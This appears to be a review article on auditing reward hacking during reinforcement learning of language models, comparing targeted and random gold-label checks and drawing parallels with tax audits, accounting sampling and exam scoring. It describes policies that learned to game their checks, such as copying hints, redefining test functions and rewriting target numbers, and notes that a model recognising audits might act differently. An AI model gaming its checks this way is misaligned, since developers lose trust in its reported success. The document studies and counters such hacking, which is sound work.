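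Knowing that hacks exist would not help much. For any method that labels accepted answers using only the logs, and for any accepted answer, there is a possible truth consistent with those logs under which the method is wrong about that answer at least half the time. A developer who has only the logs also cannot safely train against hacks, because an update that makes hacks rarer under one possible truth makes correct answers rarer under another, where the two groups are swapped. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy has the same weakness, because it uses no information about which answers are correct.

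### Steering away from audited hacks

Moya and colleagues then add audits. They use the accepted answers that an audit has shown to be hacks to compute the direction to change the model's parameters to make those hacks less likely. The same parameters also produce correct answers, so moving straight in that direction could make correct answers less likely too.

To prevent this, they remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. They assume that the check never rejects a correct answer, so every accepted answer is either correct or a hack. If total acceptance grows exactly as it would have without the correction, any reduction in hacks must produce an equal gain in correct answers. The correction must also outweigh the reward that hacks still receive. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces during training, but partial audits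 can be enough if the audited hacks point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

One experiment tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint passed the check but gave a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4 percent of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2 percent when each had a one-in-four chance of an audit.

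Dropping three quarters of the audits did little harm, perhaps partly because the task has one prominent trick, so any reasonable sample of copied hints shows the model what to avoid. A policy with many different tricks would need audits of each kind, or at least audits that also teach it to avoid the other kinds.

### Why a lone pass gains most

Li and colleagues found a better way to choose which answers to audit than picking at random, based on how training turns rewards into updates. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for its group of answers to the same prompt, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes the policy towards that answer (if positive) or away from it (if negative).

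In their LeetCode environment, a pass earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. If one answer in a group of 16 passes, the group average is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the pass has an advantage of 3.75. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. The table gives the values in between.

| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Sum over all passes |
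|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If all the passes are hacks, the group with eight passes does the most total damage, but auditing it takes eight gold labels. One label on a lone hack cancels a push of 3.75, nearly seven times as much as one label in a group with twelve hacks. Auditing a group of 16 hacks doesn't help here, because every hack would receive the same lower reward and the advantages would still be zero.

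The auditor therefore audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Suppose the budget is 20 labels and the groups have 2, 6, 9 and 12 passes. The first three groups take 17 labels, which leaves 3. The auditor then audits the group of 12 with probability 3/12, so the expected total is 20 labels.

Li and colleagues prove that, among ways of choosing whole groups by their number of passes, this order leaves the smallest total push on hacks. The proof assumes that every caught hack receives the same reward and that a label is worth no more in a group with more passes than in one with fewer. The second assumption is plausible where hard problems have few passes and most of those are hacks, but it can fail. On 144 test cases built from real training checkpoints, this order was the best of these methods in 123 and very close to the best in the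 others.

### What a caught hack should earn

Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure, which is the obvious choice, doesn't always train the policy to avoid hacks. Suppose a group of 16 answers has four hacks and twelve ordinary failures. If the auditor catches the hacks and scores them as failures, all 16 rewards are equal, so the group drops out of the update and the hacks are neither reinforced nor discouraged.

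Li and colleagues use a lower reward, the reflected penalty, which is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. In LeetCode, it is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The advantage of each of the four hacks then changes from +1.68 to −1.68, and that of each ordinary failure from −0.56 to +0.56, so training now favours ordinary failures over hacks.

### The two environments

Both environments come from earlier work. The hack in Countdown-Code is to rewrite the target number, and the hack in LeetCode is to redefine the test function. The gold label comes from a stricter check, which compares the expression with the original numbers and target in Countdown-Code and runs the real test suite in LeetCode.

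| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small set of added weights | Qwen2.5-3B, training all weights |
| Answers per step | 16 to each of 16 prompts | 8 to each of 32 prompts |
| Hacks at the start (%) | 24.2 | 25.4 |
| Share of passes audited (%) | 33 | 28 |
| Reward for a pass, a failure and a caught hack | 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5 | 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8 |

Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint where an unaudited policy had already learned to hack. The researchers fixed the main measure and the decision rule for each comparison before running it. They also obtained gold labels for all training answers to measure the true hack rate, but training used only the audited labels.

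### Low-pass groups against random ones

In LeetCode, starting audits with the groups that had the fewest passes reduced hacking to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs, each with a different random seed. With random-order audits and the same penalty and budget rule, hacking grew. The table covers the last ten steps.

| What the auditor checked | Hacks (%) | Answers that define their own tests (%) | Gold labels used per run |
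|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 1,314–1,385 |
| Random groups | 36.3–51.7 | 83.7–94.5 | 2,451–2,714 |
| Random single passes | 45.6–55.8 | 90.9–93.0 | About 2,700 |
| Nothing (one run) | 53.4 | 98.3 | 0 |

The number of labels differs mostly because the audit budget is a share of the passes, and there are fewer passes to audit once the hacks disappear. A fairer measure of targeting is the number of hacks found per label in the first five steps, when the policies were still similar. In those steps, the auditor found a hack with 55 to 63 percent of its labels when it took low-pass groups first, compared with 44 to 46 percent when it took random groups.

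A hit rate about a quarter to a third higher seems too small to explain the difference between near-total success and near-total failure. Most of the effect probably comes from the advantages, since each hack caught in a low-pass group would otherwise have been reinforced more strongly. Training then amplifies the early difference, because a policy that hacks less produces fewer hacks to reinforce.

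In Countdown-Code, one run in which the auditor checked random groups ended with 50.1 percent hacks, compared with 0.1 percent when the auditor checked low-pass groups first. The policy from the second run was also 5.3 percentage points more accurate on held-out problems. In LeetCode, the audits removed the hacks but made no detectable difference to accuracy on held-out problems.

The column for answers that define their own tests includes cases that the gold label does not flag. An answer can solve the problem properly and still include the trick, in which case it passes the real test suite and its gap is zero. In the unaudited run, every correct answer in the last ten steps included the trick. The hack rate then depends mostly on how often the honest part of the answer fails. On a set of held-out problems, the policies trained with random-group audits hacked 1.9 percent of the time on the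 easiest third and 31.8 percent on the hardest third, although they tried the trick on more than 90 percent of both. A uniform audit of easy problems would therefore have found only a small average gap, even though the policies tried the trick almost every time.

### When targeting made no difference

The choice of which groups to audit helped only in combination with the penalty. In a set of single LeetCode runs, the researchers audited eight groups at each step and varied both the choice of groups and the penalty.

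| Groups audited per step | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps (%) | Gold labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random | Same as a failure | 42.5 | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | Same as a failure | 46.4 | 3,348 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | Reflected penalty | 0.04 | 1,779 |

When a caught hack only counted as a failure, auditing the low-pass groups worked no better than auditing random groups. The audited groups stopped reinforcing hacks, but the other groups continued to. As hacking spread, the share of hacks that were in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 percent, until the eight lowest-pass groups held no more hacks than eight random ones.

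Even auditing every pass didn't reliably eliminate hacking with that reward. Three runs that did so ended with 1.4, 8.4 and 21.1 percent hacks, whereas the reflected penalty removed hacks completely in all three of its runs. The penalty's sign seems to matter more than its exact size, since one run that gave caught hacks −0.25 points, just below the reward for a failure, also suppressed hacking.

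An audit budget can also be too small. When Li and colleagues audited only 10 percent of the passes, starting with low-pass groups, the hack rate over the last ten steps was still 40 percent in one run and 45 percent in another. When they audited 20 percent, hacking nearly disappeared in both runs. At 10 percent, the corrections couldn't outweigh the reinforcement of unaudited hacks. Multiplying the correction in each audited group by 3.1 made the 10 percent budget work.

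A much heavier penalty of −11.5 points reduced hacking only temporarily. Hacking fell to about 2 percent around the middle of the run, climbed back to 10 percent by the end, and reached 45 percent within ten steps of further training. This rebound is the clearest reason for caution about the successful results. Forty steps is a short run, and nobody has tested whether hacking returns after targeted audits suppress it.

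The researchers could often predict whether a design would work by adding up, at the starting checkpoint, the advantages it would leave on hacks. They predicted that hacking would disappear if the total was negative, and they were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction beforehand. Each forecast needs a gold label for every pass on a panel of about 1,000 prompts. One Countdown-Code panel of 1,000 groups had 5,250 passes, more than three times as many as were audited in a targeted training run.

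The size of the total was a poor guide to which design was better. A more elaborate rule, which audited only part of some groups, made the total more negative than the simple rule did, but it ended with 47.8 percent hacks, compared with 31.3 percent for the simple rule. Both runs started from a later checkpoint and audited 20 percent of the passes, which had been enough from the earlier checkpoint but was not enough here. The number of audits needed probably depends on how established the hack already is.

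### Unbiased corrections that trained worse

Training can use a correction similar to the weights that make a targeted estimate unbiased. Suppose each pass has a 28 percent chance of an audit. In Countdown-Code, an unaudited hack earns a reward of 1.2. Giving a caught hack −5.94 makes the average reward for a hack equal the intended penalty of −0.8 (0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8). Sakib and colleagues instead apply the weights to whole groups. They calculate how a full audit of a group would change its advantages, then divide that change by the group's chance of an audit.

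Both methods suppressed hacking in Countdown-Code, but the resulting policies were worse at the task. The table compares their accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems with that of the policies trained by auditing low-pass groups first.

| Method | Held-out accuracy relative to low-pass-first audits (points) |
|---|---|
| Weighting single passes | 6.1 to 11.8 lower |
| Weighting whole groups, equal chances | 8.0 to 11.5 lower |
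| Weighting whole groups, higher chances for few passes (one run) | 1.2 lower |
| Auditing every pass | From 2.1 higher to 2.2 lower |

On any given batch, the group weighting matches the full audit's advantages on average. Weighting single passes does too, if the update skips the division by the standard deviation. Training with the full audit worked well, so the update that the weighted methods approximate wasn't the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that training suffered from the randomness of each estimate and from how the audits were spread over the groups. Changing only that spread recovered most of the lost performance. They haven't identified which part of the randomness hurts training.

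The low-pass rule, by contrast, accepts biased updates in exchange for lower variance. The bias arises because the rule leaves hacks in high-pass groups uncorrected unless the budget reaches those groups. It came within about two points of a full audit's accuracy with 28 percent of the labels. The frozen-policy experiment of Nomand and colleagues also supports this trade, since their unweighted estimate of the update had the lowest total error despite having the most bias.

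Weighting can still help. In LeetCode, the group weighting suppressed hacking in two of three runs and left 3.4 percent in the third. It caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although accuracy there barely changed under any method. It also suppressed hacking when the budget was 10 percent of the passes, where the plain low-pass rule failed. Dividing by a small probability makes each correction larger, which helps when there are few audits.

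Weighting single passes goes badly wrong if the method also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a Countdown-Code group has four hacks and four failures, and the auditor catches one hack and gives it a reward of −5.94. That reward raises the standard deviation and lowers the average. The caught hack ends with an advantage of −2.42, but each of the three uncaught hacks still has +0.59. Auditing the whole group with the ordinary penalty would give each of the four hacks −0.94. In a training run with the division, 19.1 percent of the last answers were hacks, compared with 0.8 percent without it.

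Li and colleagues also tried an adapted form of the correction that Moya and colleagues propose, auditing 28 percent of the passes in Countdown-Code. Hacking rose to 64.8 percent. The correction leaves the proxy reward in place, so every update still reinforces the hacks it is meant to reduce. This result is weak evidence against the original method, though. The original rule wrecked the policy within one step, and the adapted one falls outside the conditions of the theorem. The two teams also tested different models and hacks, and the result comes from a single run.

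### Labels for questions without a key

A related problem arises when training has no check and treats the policy's most common answer as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training on mathematics problems improved a model for a while and then collapsed. Before each collapse, the majority answers became less accurate, and the policy learned from its own mistakes. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the prompts whose majority answer was wrong.

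They asked which wrong majorities were most worth correcting with the true answer. Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, is the distance between a group's advantages under the majority answer and under the true one. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. If the other three are wrong too, the true answer sets all the advantages to zero, which removes the push toward the wrong result. If the other three are right, the true answer reverses every advantage, and the gap is twice as large. The true answer is therefore most useful where the policy often finds it but a wrong majority outvotes it.

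Wang and colleagues compared rules for choosing which prompts to correct. Correcting those with the largest gaps gave the best results, and training still collapsed under the other rules. But computing the gap requires the true answer, so they trained two small classifiers to predict the gap. Their method, CARE, uses signals that training already produces, including the spread of answers and the model's internal activations.

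CARE's first classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right. CARE trains on the majority answer for the prompts with the highest estimates, giving less weight to the lower estimates among them. For the other prompts, a second classifier predicts how many minority answers are correct, which determines the expected gap. CARE uses gold labels for the prompts with the largest expected gaps and drops the rest. With gold labels for 20 percent of the prompts, CARE consistently beat training on majority answers alone in mathematics and logic, and closed much of the distance to training with gold labels for every prompt.

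CARE deals with honest mistakes that the policy repeats in a majority vote, rather than with a test that the policy has learned to exploit. In CARE, one true answer settles a whole group, whereas auditing a group of hacks takes one label for each passing output. Li and colleagues still used CARE's measure to see how much their own rule could improve. In Countdown-Code, a selector that was given the true labels in advance and chose the groups with the largest gaps matched the low-pass rule with 648 labels instead of 1,403. No real auditor has that information, but a classifier like CARE's might achieve some of the saving.

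### Estimating against correcting

An October 2026 blog post by Sakib and colleagues recommends nearly the opposite target. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib's team used a fixed set of recorded attempts at software tasks and trained no model. They wanted to use a few audits to estimate, with as little random error as possible, the training signal that a full test suite would have given for every attempt, so they favoured groups with more passes.

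An auditor has to give every output some chance of selection to estimate a quantity, but can skip some groups when correcting a policy, as long as the corrections elsewhere outweigh the reinforcement that continues in the skipped groups. The labels from a correcting audit therefore aren't representative of the policy's outputs. In the first five LeetCode steps, the hack rate in the low-pass audits was 10 to 17 points higher than in the random-group audits of the same seed.

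The two aims don't always require different targets. Under the group weighting, skipping a group adds error in proportion to the square of the change an audit would have made. With the usual division by the standard deviation and the reflected penalty, the squared changes add up to the same total in every group whose passes are all hacks, whether it has two passes or ten. A group with two passes needs far fewer checks, so precision alone justifies a higher audit probability for it. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce random error on their fully labelled Countdown-Code panel, the probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. The recorded attempts that Sakib and colleagues studied presumably had a different pattern of failures, in which audits would change more in groups where many attempts passed.

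### Each audit samples a different policy

Once an audit has changed the policy, the next audit samples from a different population of outputs. The theorem of Moya and colleagues assumes that one fixed set of audits covers all the hacks the policy produces throughout training, but real training doesn't guarantee this. The failed LeetCode runs, in which hacks moved to the high-pass groups, show that a sensible audit target at the first step can become a poor one twenty steps later.

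Suppose the company trains its chatbot in ten rounds and audits ten random answers in each. Hacks make up 25 percent of the answers in the first round, 12 percent in the second, 3 percent in the third and none after that. The 100 audits would find four hacks on average. That 4 percent rate is right for the ten rounds combined, but the starting policy's rate is 25 percent and the final policy's is zero. The ten audits from a single round also give an imprecise estimate, with a standard error of 14 percentage points when the true rate is 25 percent.

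The company would learn more about the policy it plans to release if it saved 100 of its 200 checks until training ends and used them on a uniform random sample of that policy's answers. It could use the other 100 wherever they would correct the policy most, since they would not need to serve as an estimate.

The final checks should also use a different and stricter gold label. Training optimizes the policy partly for whatever label sets its rewards, and Li and colleagues warn that a strict check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots. Their experiments couldn't show this, because they treated the strict check as reliable and could run it on every answer. The company's experts have blind spots too, so people other than those who set the training rewards should judge the released policy.

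## Targeted and random checks in tax, accounting and exam scoring

Tax authorities, accountants and examination boards have long faced the same problem as the company. They have an easily obtained figure for every item (the income a taxpayer declared, the amount in a ledger, the score a machine gave) but can properly check only some of them. They too want to catch the worst errors and to know how common errors are overall.

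### Tax returns

The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits to collect unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Its operational audits collect the tax and favour returns that a risk score rates as likely to need a large correction. Its National Research Program draws a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which examiners check almost line by line. The IRS uses this sample, and not the operational audits, to train the risk score and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay.

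The IRS groups taxpayers by income and tax credits, randomly samples the groups at different rates and weights the results to match the country. The program's first study covered about 46,000 returns, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*, and included extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw valid conclusions about important subgroups.

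Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has been doing fewer of them. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much goes unpaid overall. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the correct tax for every return. In each simulated year, a selection rule used 500 entries from each return to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. Audit results became available to the rule a year late, as they usually do at the IRS, and returns were chosen at random in the first two years.

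Their own rule, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts the correction each return will need. It can automatically audit a few returns with the highest predictions. It then rescales the other predictions with an adjustable function that keeps their order. A flat setting makes all returns almost equally likely to be audited, and a steep one concentrates audits on the riskiest. The method sorts the rescaled predictions into bins, chooses a bin with probability proportional to its average, subject to a minimum, and picks a random return from it. Because the researchers know every return's inclusion probability, they can use Horvitz–Thompson weights.

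The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true average correction, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, both as a percentage of the true value.

| Returns audited | Unpaid tax found ($ million) | Bias (%) | Spread (%) | Audits that changed the tax by under $200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 12.7 | 1.5 | 14.7 | 53.1 |
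| Highest predictions (greedy) | 43.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 36.5 |
| Greedy with some random, estimate from a model | 41.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 38.3 |
| Greedy with some random, estimate from the random part only | 41.3 | 4.3 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Adaptive bins, more weight on revenue | 41.5 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Adaptive bins, more weight on precision | 40.5 | 0.6 | 24.5 | 38.3 |

Every targeted rule found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among the targeted rules were within the margin of error. The greedy rule gave a poor estimate because its model was trained mainly on returns predicted to have a lot of unpaid tax, then used to predict the rest.

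Adaptive bins removed almost all the bias but made the estimate much noisier. Its spread was 24.5 percent, which is what a random audit of roughly 215 returns would give, so the 600 targeted audits produced an estimate only as precise as about a third as many random audits would.

Combining bias and spread into one typical error changes the ranking of the methods. Greedy selection with some random audits and a model to fill in the rest gave the most accurate estimate, with a typical error of about 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for a fully random audit and 25 to 31 percent for the adaptive bins. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. The company might accept that risk when tracking its own progress, but not when quoting a hack rate to customers.

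They also tried a rule that added a bonus to the predicted score where the model was least consistent. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the bonus went to cases where the trees' predictions varied most. This rule selected people with higher incomes than the greedy rule did, but its audits didn't find more unpaid tax. The model's errors varied in size and may have been largest for the rich, so the bonus probably drew audits towards noisy cases as well as poorly understood ones.

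Random selection doesn't protect against a faulty gold label. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that the IRS adjusts its random-audit results for evasion that examiners missed. For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the final figure therefore comes from a statistical correction, and the IRS has not analysed why examiners miss so much.

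### Company accounts

Auditing standards distinguish between targeted and random checks. Under *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council's British version of an international auditing standard, an auditor may check every item, select specific items or draw a sample. Specific items might be large, suspicious or of a kind that has been wrong before. Results from them "cannot be projected to the entire population" and provide no evidence about the items left out.

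Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000. This is a complete check of one part of the population, but however many sales it covers, the smaller ones remain unexamined. The company's audit of its top 1,000 answers also leaves the lower-scoring answers unexamined.

When auditors use a sample to draw conclusions about a full set of items, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022) requires them to give every item a chance of selection and to project the errors they find to the full set. If they divide the items into groups, they project each group's errors only to that group and then add up the results.

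Suppose a firm's customers owe it £10 million on 1,000 invoices, and the 20 largest make up £6 million. The auditor checks all 20 and finds that the firm has overstated them by £300,000. The auditor then checks a random sample of 50 of the other invoices. The sample totals £200,000 and is overstated by £2,000, or 1 percent. Applying that rate to the remaining £4 million gives £40,000, so the estimated total overstatement is £340,000. The £300,000 needs no projection because the auditor checked every large invoice. Applying the large invoices' 5 percent error rate to the whole account would have given £500,000.

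Combining targeted checks with sampling is standard practice in auditing. The regulator FRC examined seven large audit firms for its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, and all of them let their teams test key items first and sample the rest. Teams rarely recorded why they had chosen the key items. When they did, they usually wrote only that they had taken everything above half of a set monetary limit, without explaining why they used half. Some teams also recorded a sample as random when they had picked the items by hand, which makes any projection from that sample less reliable.

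The firms' sample sizes show how few checks it takes to support a limited claim. The FRC tested each firm's calculator on an account worth £31.5 million, with a working limit on error of £1.2 million (3.8 percent) and no evidence from other tests. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. Under the rule of three, 79 checks that find no errors also put the likely error rate below about 3.8 percent (3/79). By the same rule, the company could show that hacks are probably below 4 percent with 75 random checks that find none, whether it has 10,000 answers or a million. If even one check finds a hack, the company needs more checks to support that claim.

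Firms can reduce these samples when other procedures have provided evidence. FRC inspectors found that teams often overestimated that evidence and checked too few items. A developer could make the same mistake by cutting expert checks because an automatic hack detector had flagged nothing.

ISA 530 also contains some useful rules for deciding what to do with the results:

- An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, and only after extra work shows that it doesn't represent the rest. An expert who finds a bizarre hack in a random sample should likewise count it in the estimate, however unlikely it seems to recur.
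- If an auditor can't carry out a check or a suitable alternative, for instance because a document is missing, the item counts as an error. The company could do the same with answers its experts can't assess. Wang, Pradel and Liu took the opposite approach when they left undecided patches out of their estimate of wrong ones.
- When several errors share a feature, the auditor may search for every item with that feature. If experts find an answer that redefines its own test function, a text search can find the others at almost no cost.

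One accounting method, monetary unit sampling, depends more on the properties of money. The auditor samples individual pounds instead of invoices and checks the invoice containing each one, so a £10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be checked as a £1,000 one. This works well for finding overstatement, because an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value. Proxy scores have no such unit. With pass-or-fail tests, every pass is worth one point, so sampling by value becomes a uniform audit of the passes and never checks the failures. A better equivalent of an invoice's value is how often users will see an answer. For best-of-64, sampling by that measure means drawing uniformly from the winners.

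In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December. Its announcement emphasizes risk-based auditing and new technology and doesn't mention the rule against projection. The IAASB aims to finalize the revisions by the end of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

### Spoken exams

Exam providers often either have a person score every answer alongside a machine, which makes the test expensive, or rely on the machine alone. Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, studied a compromise in which people rescore only some answers. Their data came from a spoken English exam with six questions, each graded on a standard scale, with an overall grade calculated from those six grades.

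They call their selection method "reward sampling", but the reward is the expected benefit of a human check. It has nothing to do with a reward model or with the rewards in reinforcement learning. For each answer, the benefit is the sum, over every grade a person might give, of

probability of that grade, given the machine's grade × resulting change in the candidate's overall grade

The probabilities come from past answers that both people and the machine had graded. In one example, when the machine gave the grade Low B1, people agreed 61 percent of the time, gave the next grade up 27 percent of the time and gave the one above that 11 percent of the time. If the overall result would rise by one step only when the answer's grade rose by two or more, the expected benefit of a check is about 0.11 steps. Checking an answer tends to have a high expected benefit when its grade is out of line with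 the candidate's other five.

The researchers simulated human rescoring by replacing the machine's grades with the human grades already in the data. The table shows how often one scoring model's overall grades were then correct. Without any checks, 66 percent were correct.

| Answers chosen for a human check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 40% checked | 80% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69 | 72 | 78 | 93 |
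| Where the machine's grade is least reliable | 70 | 73 | 80 | 93 |
| Where a check has the highest expected benefit | 74 | 82 | 88 | 95 |

At a 10 percent budget, choosing which grades to check by expected benefit gained 8 points, compared with 3 for choosing at random. Choosing the least reliable grades gained only 4, partly because correcting many of those errors didn't change the overall grade. Results were similar for the three other real scoring models. In a synthetic model with random errors, choosing by reliability did as well as choosing by benefit or slightly better.

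This agrees with the training experiments of Li and colleagues, who found that a check is more useful where it prevents a larger change to the policy. If the company ships the best of 64 answers, it can apply the same principle by checking the top-ranked answers to each prompt. A gold label for the tenth-ranked answer can't change the winner unless the nine above it turn out to be bad.

The answers chosen for correction would give a misleading estimate of accuracy, so Singla and colleagues drew a second sample to estimate it. A sample of 200 was enough for stable 95 percent intervals. Their formula for drawing this sample favours candidates whose grades look reliable, which could make accuracy look too high, but as written it gives every candidate almost the same probability, so the sample is close to uniform.

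Their selection rule could be poor at catching cheats. Some automated essay scorers have given nearly perfect marks to gibberish. If a candidate fooled the scorer equally on all six questions, the six grades would agree, and changing any one of them might not affect the overall grade. The expected benefit of a check would then be low. Similarly, the members of an ensemble disagree little about a hack that fools all of them.

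### What changes when the subject is a model

All three fields provide reasons to keep a random sample alongside the targeted one, and those reasons apply regardless of who or what produced the items. Differences in speed, reaction and scale matter more for how the company should organize its checks.

Taxpayers change their habits slowly enough for old audits to remain useful. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* explains that the IRS projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 partly from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted for newer filing patterns. A policy in training, however, can change completely within about ten steps, as it did in the LeetCode runs of Li and colleagues. If the company's experts need a day to judge a batch and the policy takes a step every ten minutes, their labels apply to a policy that is 144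 steps old. The company can pause training until the labels arrive, or treat them as evidence only about a saved earlier version.

People who fear an audit may also declare more income even if they are never audited. Henderson and colleagues left this effect out of their simulation. In the training experiments, a policy changed only through the rewards it received, so announcing a random audit programme would not by itself change it. A model that could recognize when it was being audited might behave differently. The closest equivalent to deterrence in the experiments was generalization, where penalizing an audited hack also made similar hacks less likely.

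Random checks have one less drawback for model developers than for tax agencies. More than half of the randomly audited taxpayers in the simulation owed almost nothing extra, and a real audit of such a taxpayer burdens someone who did little wrong. Checking a sound chatbot answer takes an expert's time but burdens nobody else.

The IRS can run separate programmes for targeted and random checks because its random sample is so large. With 15,000 random checks, the company could measure a hack rate of 4.8 percent with a standard error of about 0.2 points, and about 1,500 of those checks would fall in the top tenth of scores. With 100 random checks, the standard error would be about 2 points, and only about ten checks would fall in the top tenth. The company therefore has more reason than the IRS to include its targeted checks in the estimate when it audits a finished model.
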